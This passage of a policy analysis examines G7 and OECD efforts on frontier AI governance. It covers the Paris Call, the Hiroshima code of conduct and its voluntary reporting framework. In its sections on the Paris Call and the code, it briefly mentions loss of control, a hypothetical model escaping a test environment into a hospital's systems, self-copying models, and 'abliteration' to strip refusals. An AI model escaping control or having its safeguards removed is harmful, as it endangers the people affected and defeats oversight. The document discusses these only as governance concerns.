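
Two weeks after the summit, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, called the executives' offer self-serving but argued that the G7 should accept it with changes. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he says the companies want common standards mainly because conflicting national rules would break up their market.

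In his view, technical standards alone would solve the companies' problem and let governments "appear to be doing something". He would add standards for how companies behave in the market, such as whether they let outside developers connect to their models, provide access to computing power and accept audits. Governments and civil society would have to help write these rules, and governments would oversee the process. The rules would also have to be enforceable, because he considers a voluntary standard "only a suggestion".

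Wheeler's case for enforcement is strong, and Hassabis partly concedes it by proposing that his own tests become compulsory later. The behavioural standards would be harder to agree on because they would add competition policy to a negotiation in which the United States had not yet accepted even common safety tests. A narrower body could probably start sooner.

He also treats the speeches at the lunch as more of a joint offer than they were. He reads Amodei's warning about splintering as a plea for uniform regulation, although Axios understood it as a call for unity against authoritarian states. He thinks Altman sounded ready to govern if nations would not, but Altman asked governments to keep that role.

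Wheeler cites the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision as evidence that the G7 can create standards with force behind them. He is right that the G7 founded the task force in 1989, though its mandate did not include terrorist financing until 2001.

He is wrong that the G7 leaders created the Basel Committee after the 2008 financial crisis. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of rich countries that included all of today's G7 members, founded it in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted international payments. The committee is slightly older than the G7, and after 2008 it wrote the stricter bank rules known as Basel III, which the G20 leaders endorsed in 2010. The Financial Stability Forum would have been a better example, since G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set it up in 1999 and the G20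 turned it into the Financial Stability Board in 2009.

Both bodies Wheeler cited added many members after they were founded. The task force started with the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries, and now has about 40 members. The Basel Committee admitted China, India and Brazil, among others, in 2009. An AI body might find it harder to expand. Amodei and Macron both wanted cooperation among democracies partly to keep frontier models away from authoritarian governments, but a body without China would have no authority over Chinese developers.

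The two bodies also enforce their standards differently:

| | Financial Action Task Force | Basel Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who must change something? | Governments, which pass laws against money laundering | Bank regulators, which write the standards into national rules |
| Who checks? | Experts from other member countries | Other members, who publish assessments |
| What happens after a failure? | The task force can list the country publicly, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with it | A regulator can penalise a bank, but the committee cannot penalise a country |

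Wheeler says that neither body's standards were voluntary in practice. That is fair for banks, which have to obey their national regulators, but less so for powerful governments. The Basel Committee wanted its members to apply the last part of Basel III from January 2023, but American regulators did not propose their version until July 2023.

This difference matters for AI because most leading developers are American. The task force can put pressure on a small country because its members control access to the main financial centres. The other six G7 members have no similar leverage over the United States, so a standard would bind OpenAI or Anthropic there only if American law or an American regulator adopted it.

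The task force was also slow to enforce its standards. It issued its first recommendations within a year of its founding in 1989, but did not publish a list of uncooperative countries until 2000. An AI body that took 11 years to reach that stage would miss many generations of models.

### The Paris Call of 9 November

On 9 November, Macron gathered about 50 people, including heads of government, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The declaration they produced lists "the G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts it builds on, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The others include safety commitments from an AI summit in Seoul and the Hiroshima Process, the G7's earlier work on advanced AI.

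The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also includes ten companies and four civil society organisations, among them LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety group. By 10 November, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Japanese company Sakana AI had dropped off it without explanation.

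The table shows the G7 countries' position in the list of 10 November.

| G7 country | Did the government sign? | Companies that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Cohere |
| France | Yes | Mistral AI |
| Germany | No | Black Forest Labs |
| Italy | No | Domyn |
| Japan | Yes | None (Sakana AI was on the first list) |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Synthesia |
| United States | No | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI |

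The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Google's absence is striking because Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had asked for common standards at Évian. Two of the three American-owned companies whose leaders had supported international cooperation at the lunch did sign.

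#### Evaluation

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to cover cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

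A common testing format would make results easier for governments to compare without requiring them to adopt a single regulator. If two institutes test the same model with different questions, a government cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a more dangerous model or an easier test. The declaration gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which could make methods available to countries with little expertise of their own.

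The signatories do not set a common limit on risk, such as a ban on releasing any model that gives an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. Without such a limit, two developers could publish identical results and make opposite decisions about release. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc.

#### Responsibility

The second commitment makes everyone who builds or uses AI accountable according to their role. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and independent evaluation. Developers have no standards to comply with in countries whose authorities have not set or recognised any. Trump's order of 2 June does not authorise mandatory licensing, so the promise may require little of American companies at home.

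The developers make more specific promises of their own. They commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The clause on internal use is valuable because a model can cause harm before its developer offers it to customers. But the developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and nobody else has the right to decide when that condition is met.

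They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which alters a model's internal workings so that it no longer tends to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can try this, and the developer cannot shut that copy down. The declaration asks signatories to deal with the risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but offers no method.

#### Incident reporting and verification

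The declaration's passage on information sharing calls rapid alert systems "essential", but its specific provisions are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but have not agreed to set one up.

If a developer discovered that a model had broken out of a test environment and reached a hospital's computers, the declaration would encourage the company to warn governments and other developers. It does not specify whom the company should contact, how soon, or who would pass the warning to a country that has not signed. Governments made a firmer promise to offer whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation.

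Verification means checking that companies and governments do what they have promised. The word appears once in the French and Dutch versions, in an opening list of areas where the signatories want quick results. It is missing from the same list in the Canadian version, which may mean that someone added it late. None of the three commitments describes a verification system. Independent evaluation could serve as a partial check on companies, but nobody is assigned to check the governments.

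#### How much it adds to Évian

The November Paris Call covers much of what the leaders left out in June. In the growth statement, the leaders ask officials to discuss AI and share information, while the Paris Call contains promises by developers and specifies what evaluations should cover. Kirton found no general commitments on AI in the Évian texts but would find several in the Paris Call. Neither the growth statement nor the Paris Call includes deadlines, money or penalties, or makes a permanent body responsible for following up.

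It does not address the access problem that worried the allies at Évian. The signatories want AI to be "widely available to all", but no clause limits a government's power to cut off foreign users, and the government that had used that power did not sign.

Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call, which remains open to other signatories. It is not a G7 text, because the governments of the United States, Germany and Italy did not sign it. It refers to the AI meeting at Évian but does not cite the growth statement, which contains little it could have built on.

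It resembles the platform for common standards that Macron announced on 17 June, and he may have concluded that a coalition of willing governments and companies was the only way to get one. But he had described a platform for democracies, and Bahrain is a monarchy whose king holds most of the power.

In October the United Kingdom and Canada renewed an AI security partnership that includes coordinated evaluations and technical standards (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the November meeting that he would pursue international AI standards when the United Kingdom leads the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026)). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and human control of AI (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts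 Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)).

One advantage of the G20 over the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to it. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Burnham needs both countries. *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the White House opposes global governance of AI. Burnham may therefore have to present common tests as technical cooperation to get American support.

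## How the Hiroshima Process works

Some of what the executives asked for at Évian already existed in a weaker, voluntary form. In 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and since February 2025 those organisations have been able to publish answers to a standard questionnaire about how they apply it. Both belong to the Hiroshima Process, which the leaders began at their 2023 summit in Hiroshima, Japan. The answers cover a company's general practices, so the allies could not have used them in June 2026 to determine whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

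### From the mandate to the policy framework

In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the leaders told ministers to set up the process through a G7 working group, according to the text in *G7 and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The group was to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI and hold discussions by the end of 2023 on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The leaders suggested that the discussions cover governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use.

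Like the Évian pledge, the Hiroshima mandate was a request to talk, but it included a deadline and a working group. Although the leaders did not mention a code of conduct, their ministers had one ready within six months. A weak mandate can therefore still lead to a substantial text if officials want to write one.

On 7 September 2023 the digital ministers welcomed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. The leaders then welcomed a set of guiding principles and the code of conduct in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), dated 30 October. Both texts have the same eleven headings, and the code explains in more detail what a developer should do under each. The leaders called on developers to commit to the code and instructed ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

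G7 ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December (G7, 2023). It combines the OECD report, the principles, the code and a programme of joint projects, including one to test ideas for countering disinformation. The ministers also extended the principles from developers to everyone who supplies or uses advanced AI, where each is relevant to them. They added a twelfth principle, on using AI responsibly and improving people's digital skills.

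Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* calls the framework the first policy package of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed on. Agreement was easier because no member had to change its laws. The ministers recognised that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members".

### The eleven actions in the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for developers of the most advanced systems, including foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies build products on).

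| Group | Actions | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and mitigation before release | 1 | Find and reduce risks throughout development, using both internal and independent external testing |
| Monitoring after release | 2 | Watch for flaws, incidents and misuse, for example by rewarding outsiders who report them |
| Transparency | 3, 4, 5 | Publish a report on every significant new release; share information about incidents; disclose risk management policies |
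| Security | 6 | Protect model weights, servers and data against intruders and dishonest staff |
| Content marking | 7 | Use watermarks or similar techniques to identify AI-generated content, "where technically feasible" |
| Research | 8, 9 | Invest in safety research, and in AI for problems such as climate change, health and education |
| Standards and data | 10, 11 | Help develop international technical standards; protect personal data and intellectual property |

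Action 1 has the longest list of dangers. Developers should consider whether a model makes it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether it could interfere with critical infrastructure, and whether it could copy itself or train other models. They should also consider whether it can discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, bearing in mind that the same ability helps defenders. G7 finance ministers were worried about this last danger in May 2026, about two and a half years after the G7 had named it.

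Under the code, developers should not build or release systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the G7 did not define "substantial" or appoint anyone to decide which risks qualify. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its model, added a filter and released the model could reasonably claim to have followed the code.

The G7 governments described the code as interim guidance while they developed "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. They also allowed jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to it, a phrase their digital ministers also used in 2026 about protecting minors.

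### How the reporting framework works

In the code, the governments promised to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help developers stay accountable. Italy took up that promise during its 2024 G7 presidency. After the digital ministers' Trento Declaration of 15 March, their working group asked the OECD to find a suitable method, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer. The reporting framework launched on 7 February 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

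According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an organisation may take part only if it develops or deploys advanced AI and is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. No Chinese company has reported.

The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
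- managing risks and securing information
- publishing information about AI systems
- internal governance and handling incidents
- marking AI-generated content
- research on safety and social risks
- benefits for people and the world

Almost all the questions were open-ended, and respondents could answer at any length. Each section heading in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* shows which of the eleven actions the section covers.

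According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work before they publish its report. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but they do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", short for Hiroshima AI Process. The listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

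The only sanction is removal from the list. The OECD may delist an organisation that has not reported for more than a year, has given inaccurate information or has acted inconsistently with its report. The OECD can establish the first ground from reporting dates alone, but someone outside it would probably have to discover the other two kinds of problem, because OECD staff do not check the substance of reports.

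#### How many organisations have reported

The OECD published 19 reports in April 2025, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The total reached 25 by the end of that year. By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed another 35 from 2026, 31 of them dated 2 October.

| Reporting organisation's country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 (to 30 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
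| France | 0 | 10 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Countries outside the G7 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

All of the net growth came from France, which held the presidency, and Canada. Italy led the work on the framework in 2024, but no Italian company has used it. No organization reports from Britain, but Google, which owns the London-based Google DeepMind, reports from the United States.

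The total is also a poor measure of how well the reports cover frontier AI companies. The organisations that have filed reports include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Of the 12 companies expected at the Évian lunch, five have a report from 2026: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, OpenAI and Salesforce. Meta has never filed a report.

More than 50 organisations promised in May 2026 to complete the new questionnaire, but only about 20 of them had a report on the list six months later. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed a second report by 30 November 2026, including Amazon and SoftBank. More than a year had passed since each of the nine first reported, so the OECD could delist them under its rule.

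#### The May 2026 update

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May, the day before the digital ministers met in Paris, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). It wanted more small and medium-sized companies to take part, and said the revisions extend the framework "beyond large model developers" (OECD, 2026).

Respondents now state whether they build models, build applications on top of them or use AI systems in their own work. Each question is labelled with the roles it applies to. Many questions begin with a list of practices to tick, followed by space for an explanation. A company can also name the tools it uses from an OECD catalogue. New questions cover AI agents, including whether a person can interrupt one while it is acting.

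The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 main questions, down from 39, but the form is not necessarily shorter, since the question on cybersecurity alone has five parts. The most useful addition for frontier models is probably question 1A, on how an organisation decides when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", which the code left open. A company without formal thresholds may describe its other decision procedures, so it can answer without naming any result that would make it hold back a model.

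Companies helped with the redesign. Microsoft said in a company report, summarised by IT Brief Australia, that it had contributed through an informal OECD-led task force that developed the new version. This gave the OECD practical advice on what companies could answer, but it also let a respondent influence the questions it would be asked.

### One question, from the code to the published answer

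Under Action 1 of the code, developers should test a model at several points, "in particular before deployment", using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The G7 suggests methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

The OECD turned this into question 1c of the 2025 questionnaire, which asked each organisation to describe how it tests whether a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage".

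OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published on 15 April 2025, describes the company's external testing in five paragraphs. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. They had access for several months to versions of the model from different stages of training. OpenAI had also worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo.

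OpenAI reports who did the testing and roughly how long it took, but not how many attacks succeeded or what it changed as a result. Its answer to question 1a gives some idea of what would delay a release, since a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards first. Details of the GPT-4o tests are in a separate, linked document.

Anthropic answered the same question in one sentence. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the risk assessment section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. That section may contain more information than OpenAI's five paragraphs, so the short answer is not evidence of weaker testing. But Anthropic can change the website at any time, and a reader a year later may not find what the company was describing in April 2025. Both answers would pass the OECD's checks, which cover whether a company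 has answered and whether its links work.

In version 2.0, both companies would start by ticking boxes for internal red-teaming and independent third-party red-teaming, and would state whether a national AI safety institute took part. They would then explain who can approve a release and what evidence that person needs. A reader could compare the ticks in seconds. However, a company that hired two outside testers for a day could tick the same box as one that hired 100 for several months.

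### What studies of the reports found

The OECD (2025) studied the first 20 submissions and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. The study relied on the companies' descriptions, and large firms have more people to write them, which could explain part of the difference.

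Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that those reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure. He also noted that the organisations emphasised European Union law as an influence on how they govern AI. A company may therefore need some of the practices in its voluntary report for legal reasons anyway.

Bogen and colleagues carried out the most thorough independent study, covering 24 submissions. They also received 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed developers, users of AI systems and civil society groups.

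They found large differences in completeness. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues counted 10 for Anthropic, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. About a third linked heavily to outside material, and about a third referred back to their own earlier answers. Several organisations marked questions as not applicable, sometimes with good reason. TELUS Digital, for example, did so for several sections because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

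According to the study, some developers of the largest models gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on documents they had already published, although developers of the largest models face the most public scrutiny and have the most staff to answer questions.

The reports were even harder to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policies with information about particular models, and one focused on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users. A hospital choosing between two suppliers might find that one report describes how the supplier tests its own models, while the other describes how the supplier's staff use another company's models.

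Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely included error rates or other results. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, since an organisation can truthfully answer "Does your organization do X?" without explaining how well it does it.

Researchers found limited interest in the framework. About half of the survey respondents had heard of it but did not know it in detail. Of the 17 organisations that helped the OECD develop it, fewer than half submitted a report.

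Version 2.0 deals with several of these problems. Separate roles should make it clearer which reports a reader can compare, and tick-boxes give every respondent the same list of practices. The new form still has a question about which metrics a company uses but none about its scores, or about whether anyone independent has audited its answers.

### Criticism and defence

Critics can fairly object that companies control almost all of the process. Each company decides whether to report and writes its own answers. The OECD does not verify those answers, and nobody can fine a company for failing to follow the code. Bogen and colleagues warn that unless observers know what companies actually do, they may come to see the reports as a compliance formality or a public relations exercise.

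Voluntary reporting can also reward vagueness, because journalists and competitors can use published failure rates against a company but can't do the same with a description of a "robust process". Bogen and colleagues think some companies may resist closer comparison for this reason. Participants raised objections when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports. The researchers had interviewed people at 11 organisations that were willing to report, so companies that stayed away might object more strongly.

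Defenders of the framework reply that it was designed to help companies learn from each other, and that public reports can lead them towards the same terms, definitions and evaluations. Shared terms would help with the international tests that Altman and Hassabis proposed, because testers in Tokyo and Washington would need to mean the same thing by "red-teaming" or "incident". The questionnaire is one of the few places where companies from several countries answer under the same headings.

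A voluntary scheme can also include countries with different laws. The EU has binding rules for general-purpose models, while Trump's order of 2 June withheld authority for mandatory licensing in the United States. Neither has to change its law for a company to file a Hiroshima report. The OECD presents this kind of transparency as a supplement to regulation.

Companies may benefit from writing their answers even if nobody reads them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports that participants found internal benefits. According to Bogen and colleagues, the process can help an organisation decide who is responsible for what and notice gaps in its policies. The evidence comes mostly from organisations that chose to take part, so it probably overstates the benefit for a reluctant company.

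These are good reasons to keep the framework, but they do not answer the complaint about verification, since two companies can use the same words and one can still be wrong. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of their reports were independently audited, who audited them and what the auditors found. This would not require a new law, and the G7 could add the question to the form without losing the flexibility that brought different countries in.

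### The Friends Group

Japan set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to win support from governments outside the G7. By January 2026 it had grown to 57 countries and one region, according to Bogen and colleagues. Members support the aim of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but joining does not make the code binding on their companies.

The group adopted an action plan for 2026 at its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Its Partners' Community of companies and international organisations, which had 27 members by January, helps the governments put the process into practice and encourages developers to report. CAIDP joined the community in October 2025. In their May 2026 declaration, the G7's digital ministers welcomed the arrival of more developing countries.

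The Friends Group lets a country with no large AI developer join discussions about advanced AI without negotiating a treaty or copying another country's law. Membership does not give the country's companies a right to report, because the OECD's conditions for reporting do not include it.

The members probably have the most influence through what they buy. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments in the group could count a meaningful Hiroshima report in a supplier's favour when awarding contracts or funding. If enough of them did this, companies that have stayed out, such as Meta, would have a commercial reason to report, and those already on the list would lose that advantage if the OECD removed them.

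## How the Évian text differs from earlier G7 texts on AI

The G7 leaders mentioned the Hiroshima Process in their texts of 2023, 2024 and 2025, but not at Évian. Tanner and colleagues noticed the omission, which came less than three weeks after the G7's digital ministers had backed the process. The leaders also wrote much less about AI than at the previous two summits, except on its effects on minors. They gave the work to finance and cybersecurity officials, who had little part in the earlier AI texts.

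### Hiroshima and Apulia

The G7 leaders' communiqué from their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, which CAIDP reproduces in part, has about 250 words on AI, in a paragraph that also covers quantum technologies and virtual worlds. The leaders wanted rules for new technologies to reflect democratic values such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and they supported international technical standards. They also told ministers to start the Hiroshima Process.

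On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders issued a separate statement of about 360 words calling on developers of advanced AI to commit to the new code of conduct (G7, 2023). They also gave ministers until the end of the year to write a work plan for taking the process further. The leaders did not repeat their appeal to developers at any of the next three summits.

A year later, at their summit in Apulia, Italy, the G7 leaders devoted roughly 1,000 words of a much longer communiqué to AI. They discussed its use in courts, armed forces and developing countries, but were most specific about two subjects. One was the reporting framework, which their ministers were already developing with the OECD. The leaders looked forward to a pilot before the ministers met in October, and planned a "brand" for organisations that took part.

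The other was work. The leaders asked their labour ministers for an action plan on AI in the workplace, and the plan existed by the following summer, when the leaders cited it by name. They had used the verb "ask", as they did at Évian, which is another reason not to read much into that word. Having a document to produce helped the labour ministers.

At Apulia, the leaders also promised closer coordination between their national AI institutes, to reach a shared understanding of risk management and advance international standards. This was probably the nearest they had come to the common testing that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis asked for at Évian. The leaders did not mention the institutes in the growth statement two years later.

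### Kananaskis and the turn to adoption

At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the G7 leaders issued a separate statement on AI (G7, 2025), with about 1,000 words in the main text and 750 in an annex on smaller companies. It is mainly about getting governments and businesses to use AI more. The leaders treated the risks largely as side effects, such as pressure on electricity grids, job losses in the arts and poorer countries falling behind. They did not discuss cyberattacks or the dangers of the most capable models.

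The leaders' vocabulary had also changed. In October 2023 and at Apulia, they wrote of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. At Kananaskis they wrote "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", and "safe" appeared only in the title of the previous year's labour plan. Kananaskis was the first G7 summit after Trump returned to office, so the US government may have asked for the change, but this is a guess based on the timing.

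The Kananaskis statement and its annex mention the Hiroshima Process five times, mostly as a way to build trust among small firms that buy AI. The leaders promised to "raise awareness" of the reporting framework but did not ask developers to follow the code or file a report. So the leaders had begun to ask less of developers a year before Évian.

#### What became of the Kananaskis initiatives

The leaders named several products at Kananaskis, and officials delivered most of them within ten months. Only the work plan on AI and energy had a firm deadline, the end of 2025. G7 energy ministers agreed on the plan in Toronto on 30 October, two months early (G7, 2025).

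For government services, the leaders launched a competition called the GovAI Grand Challenge and set up a G7 AI Network of public-sector specialists. According to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Launch of the G7 GovAI Grand Challenge* (2025), the competition began with two weeks of "Rapid Solution Labs", in which teams built AI tools for real problems in public administration. It attracted more than 100 entries from G7 countries and the EU. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the organisers chose seven for further funding, including tools for completing government forms and reducing routine work in hospitals. Each would receive up to $10,000.

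The network also had to produce a catalogue of AI tools that governments could share. The Government of Canada's *G7 AI Solution Directory* is a page of links to six catalogues, one of which was still under development at the end of March 2026. None appears to come from Italy, Japan or the United States. An official looking for software to reuse would have to search each catalogue separately, in English, French or German. The promised guide to expanding successful projects, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector* (2026), came out on 30 March.

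To help smaller companies, the G7 industry and digital ministers presented a "blueprint" of policy options and case studies in Montréal on 9 December, along with a toolkit for firms that use AI (G7, 2025). Talent exchanges had moved more slowly. The leaders had intended to expand them, but six months later the ministers still said only that they "plan to support" opportunities for students.

It is harder to say how much national spending followed from the Kananaskis summit. The G7's *SME AI Adoption Roadmap* (2025) lists what each member is doing for smaller firms, but the German entry includes more than €3.5 billion invested since 2018, seven years before the summit. In *From commitments to coordination*, published in *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, Federica Marconi, a researcher at the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome, cites the EU's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI as an example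 of progress since Kananaskis, but the European Commission had announced that plan four months before the summit.

The Kananaskis statement deserves more credit than it usually gets in discussions of AI safety, because the leaders said what they wanted officials to produce and anyone can now check whether it exists. But these products were easy to deliver, since officials could mostly complete them without persuading an AI company to do anything. Publishing a blueprint also doesn't show that small firms have started using AI because of it.

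### The four summits compared

The word counts in the table are approximate. The Hiroshima column includes the October 2023 statement, which the leaders issued under the same Japanese presidency.

| | Hiroshima 2023 | Apulia 2024 | Kananaskis 2025 | Évian 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of AI text | 250 words in May, 360 in October | 1,000 words | 1,750 words with the annex | 106 words on frontier models; other passages in the minors and cancer calls |
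| Main subject | Governance of generative and other advanced AI | Compatible national rules; AI at work | Adoption by governments and smaller firms; energy | Frontier models in finance and cybersecurity |
| Whom it addresses | Ministers; developers of advanced AI | Digital and labour ministers; national AI institutes | G7 governments and their ministers | Finance ministers, central bank governors and cyber officials |
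| Instrument created | Hiroshima Process, with its principles and code | Labour action plan; plan for a reporting "brand" | Grand Challenge, AI Network and Adoption Roadmap | None |
| Monitoring | Review of the principles and code "as necessary" | Pilot of the reporting framework | None for the statement as a whole; data analysis on energy | None on frontier models; ministers assess progress on minors |
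| Deadline | End of 2023 | October 2024 for the pilot | End of 2025 for the energy plan | None on frontier models; end of 2026 on minors |

The length of a G7 text on AI is a poor guide to its importance. The leaders began the Hiroshima Process with a single sentence, and the resulting code is better known than anything from Kananaskis, where they wrote about seven times as much on AI as in the May 2023 communiqué. The weakness of the Évian paragraph lies less in its length than in the last three rows of its column, since even a very short text can name a product and a date.

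In 2025 the G7 leaders made more commitments on digital technologies than in any previous year. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 37 at the 2023 summit, 33 in 2024 and 70 in 2025. Its percentages imply that about 28 of the 2024 commitments and about 47 of the 2025 ones were about AI. Scott dates the Hiroshima Process to October 2023, whereas the leaders had ordered it in May, but this hardly affects the trend.

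The G7 Research Group counts 182 commitments from Évian across all subjects, and describes the technology outcome as a promise to protect children and young people. Before the summit, Scott had expected leaders to focus on improving AI safety and establishing strong international governance, which was a reasonable forecast given the three previous years. Counting commitments gives a small competition the same weight as a code of conduct, so 2025 was not necessarily a better year for AI governance than 2023.

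#### What Évian adds

Of the four summits, only Évian produced a leaders' text about "frontier" models. Earlier texts referred to generative AI, foundation models or advanced systems. At Kananaskis, the leaders mostly treated AI as a single technology that everyone should use. At Évian, they singled out the most capable models because those models had recently changed.

The leaders had also never treated AI so directly as a problem for banks and cyber defenders. The Apulia communiqué's cybersecurity chapter covers ransomware and attacks on energy systems without mentioning AI, and its finance chapter mentions AI once, as a topic for a conference on well-being. By 2026 the leaders wanted central bank governors to discuss AI. This is an advance because these officials can change how banks prepare for an attack.

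AI companies gained a larger role too. Officials had consulted industry throughout the Hiroshima Process, but at Évian the heads of AI companies sat with the leaders. The leaders also named "tech companies" among those who should coordinate with finance ministers. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, sees the arrangement of the meeting as a sign of shifting power. It overstates the executives' role when it writes that they and the leaders together committed to protecting minors, because the call on minors is a government text that no executive signed.

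#### What Évian drops

In 2023 the leaders set out what they expected of advanced AI developers. At Évian they invited technology companies into a discussion but set no general expectations for frontier model developers. The growth statement does not ask these developers to test a model before release, report an incident or publish anything. The main exception is in the minors call, where the leaders expect chatbot providers to protect young users.

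The AI paragraph in the growth statement also contains nothing about human rights, democratic values or a "human-centric" approach, principles the leaders had mentioned in connection with AI at Hiroshima, Apulia or Kananaskis. They did not mention the OECD's work on AI, or the help for developing countries that took up a large part of the Apulia and Kananaskis texts.

The practical loss is smaller than this list suggests, because the code was voluntary and remains in place whether or not the leaders mention it again. A developer that ignored it in 2025 would probably have ignored another mention in 2026. But the omission deprives the process of some publicity, which a voluntary scheme needs, and leaves officials with one fewer recent text to quote when they try to persuade a reluctant company.

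### The digital ministers' declaration of 29 May

The G7 digital and technology ministers had covered much of what the leaders left out in a declaration they adopted in Paris 19 days before the summit ended. Its four priorities were secure AI, adoption by smaller firms, the resilience and energy use of the digital sector, and the protection of minors.

Under the first priority, the ministers recognised that people may misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They commended the revised Hiroshima reporting framework as a key platform for making companies' approaches to risk more coherent. They also promised talks with the OECD and members of the international network of AI testing bodies on making different ways of assessing AI risk easier to compare. The executives raised similar subjects over lunch in Évian.

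The ministers cited "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the reporting framework as a sign of success. That was optimistic, since most of the organisations that had just promised new reports did not file them by the end of November. The ministers backed the questionnaire and hoped more companies would answer it but, like the leaders at Kananaskis, did not call on developers to apply the code.

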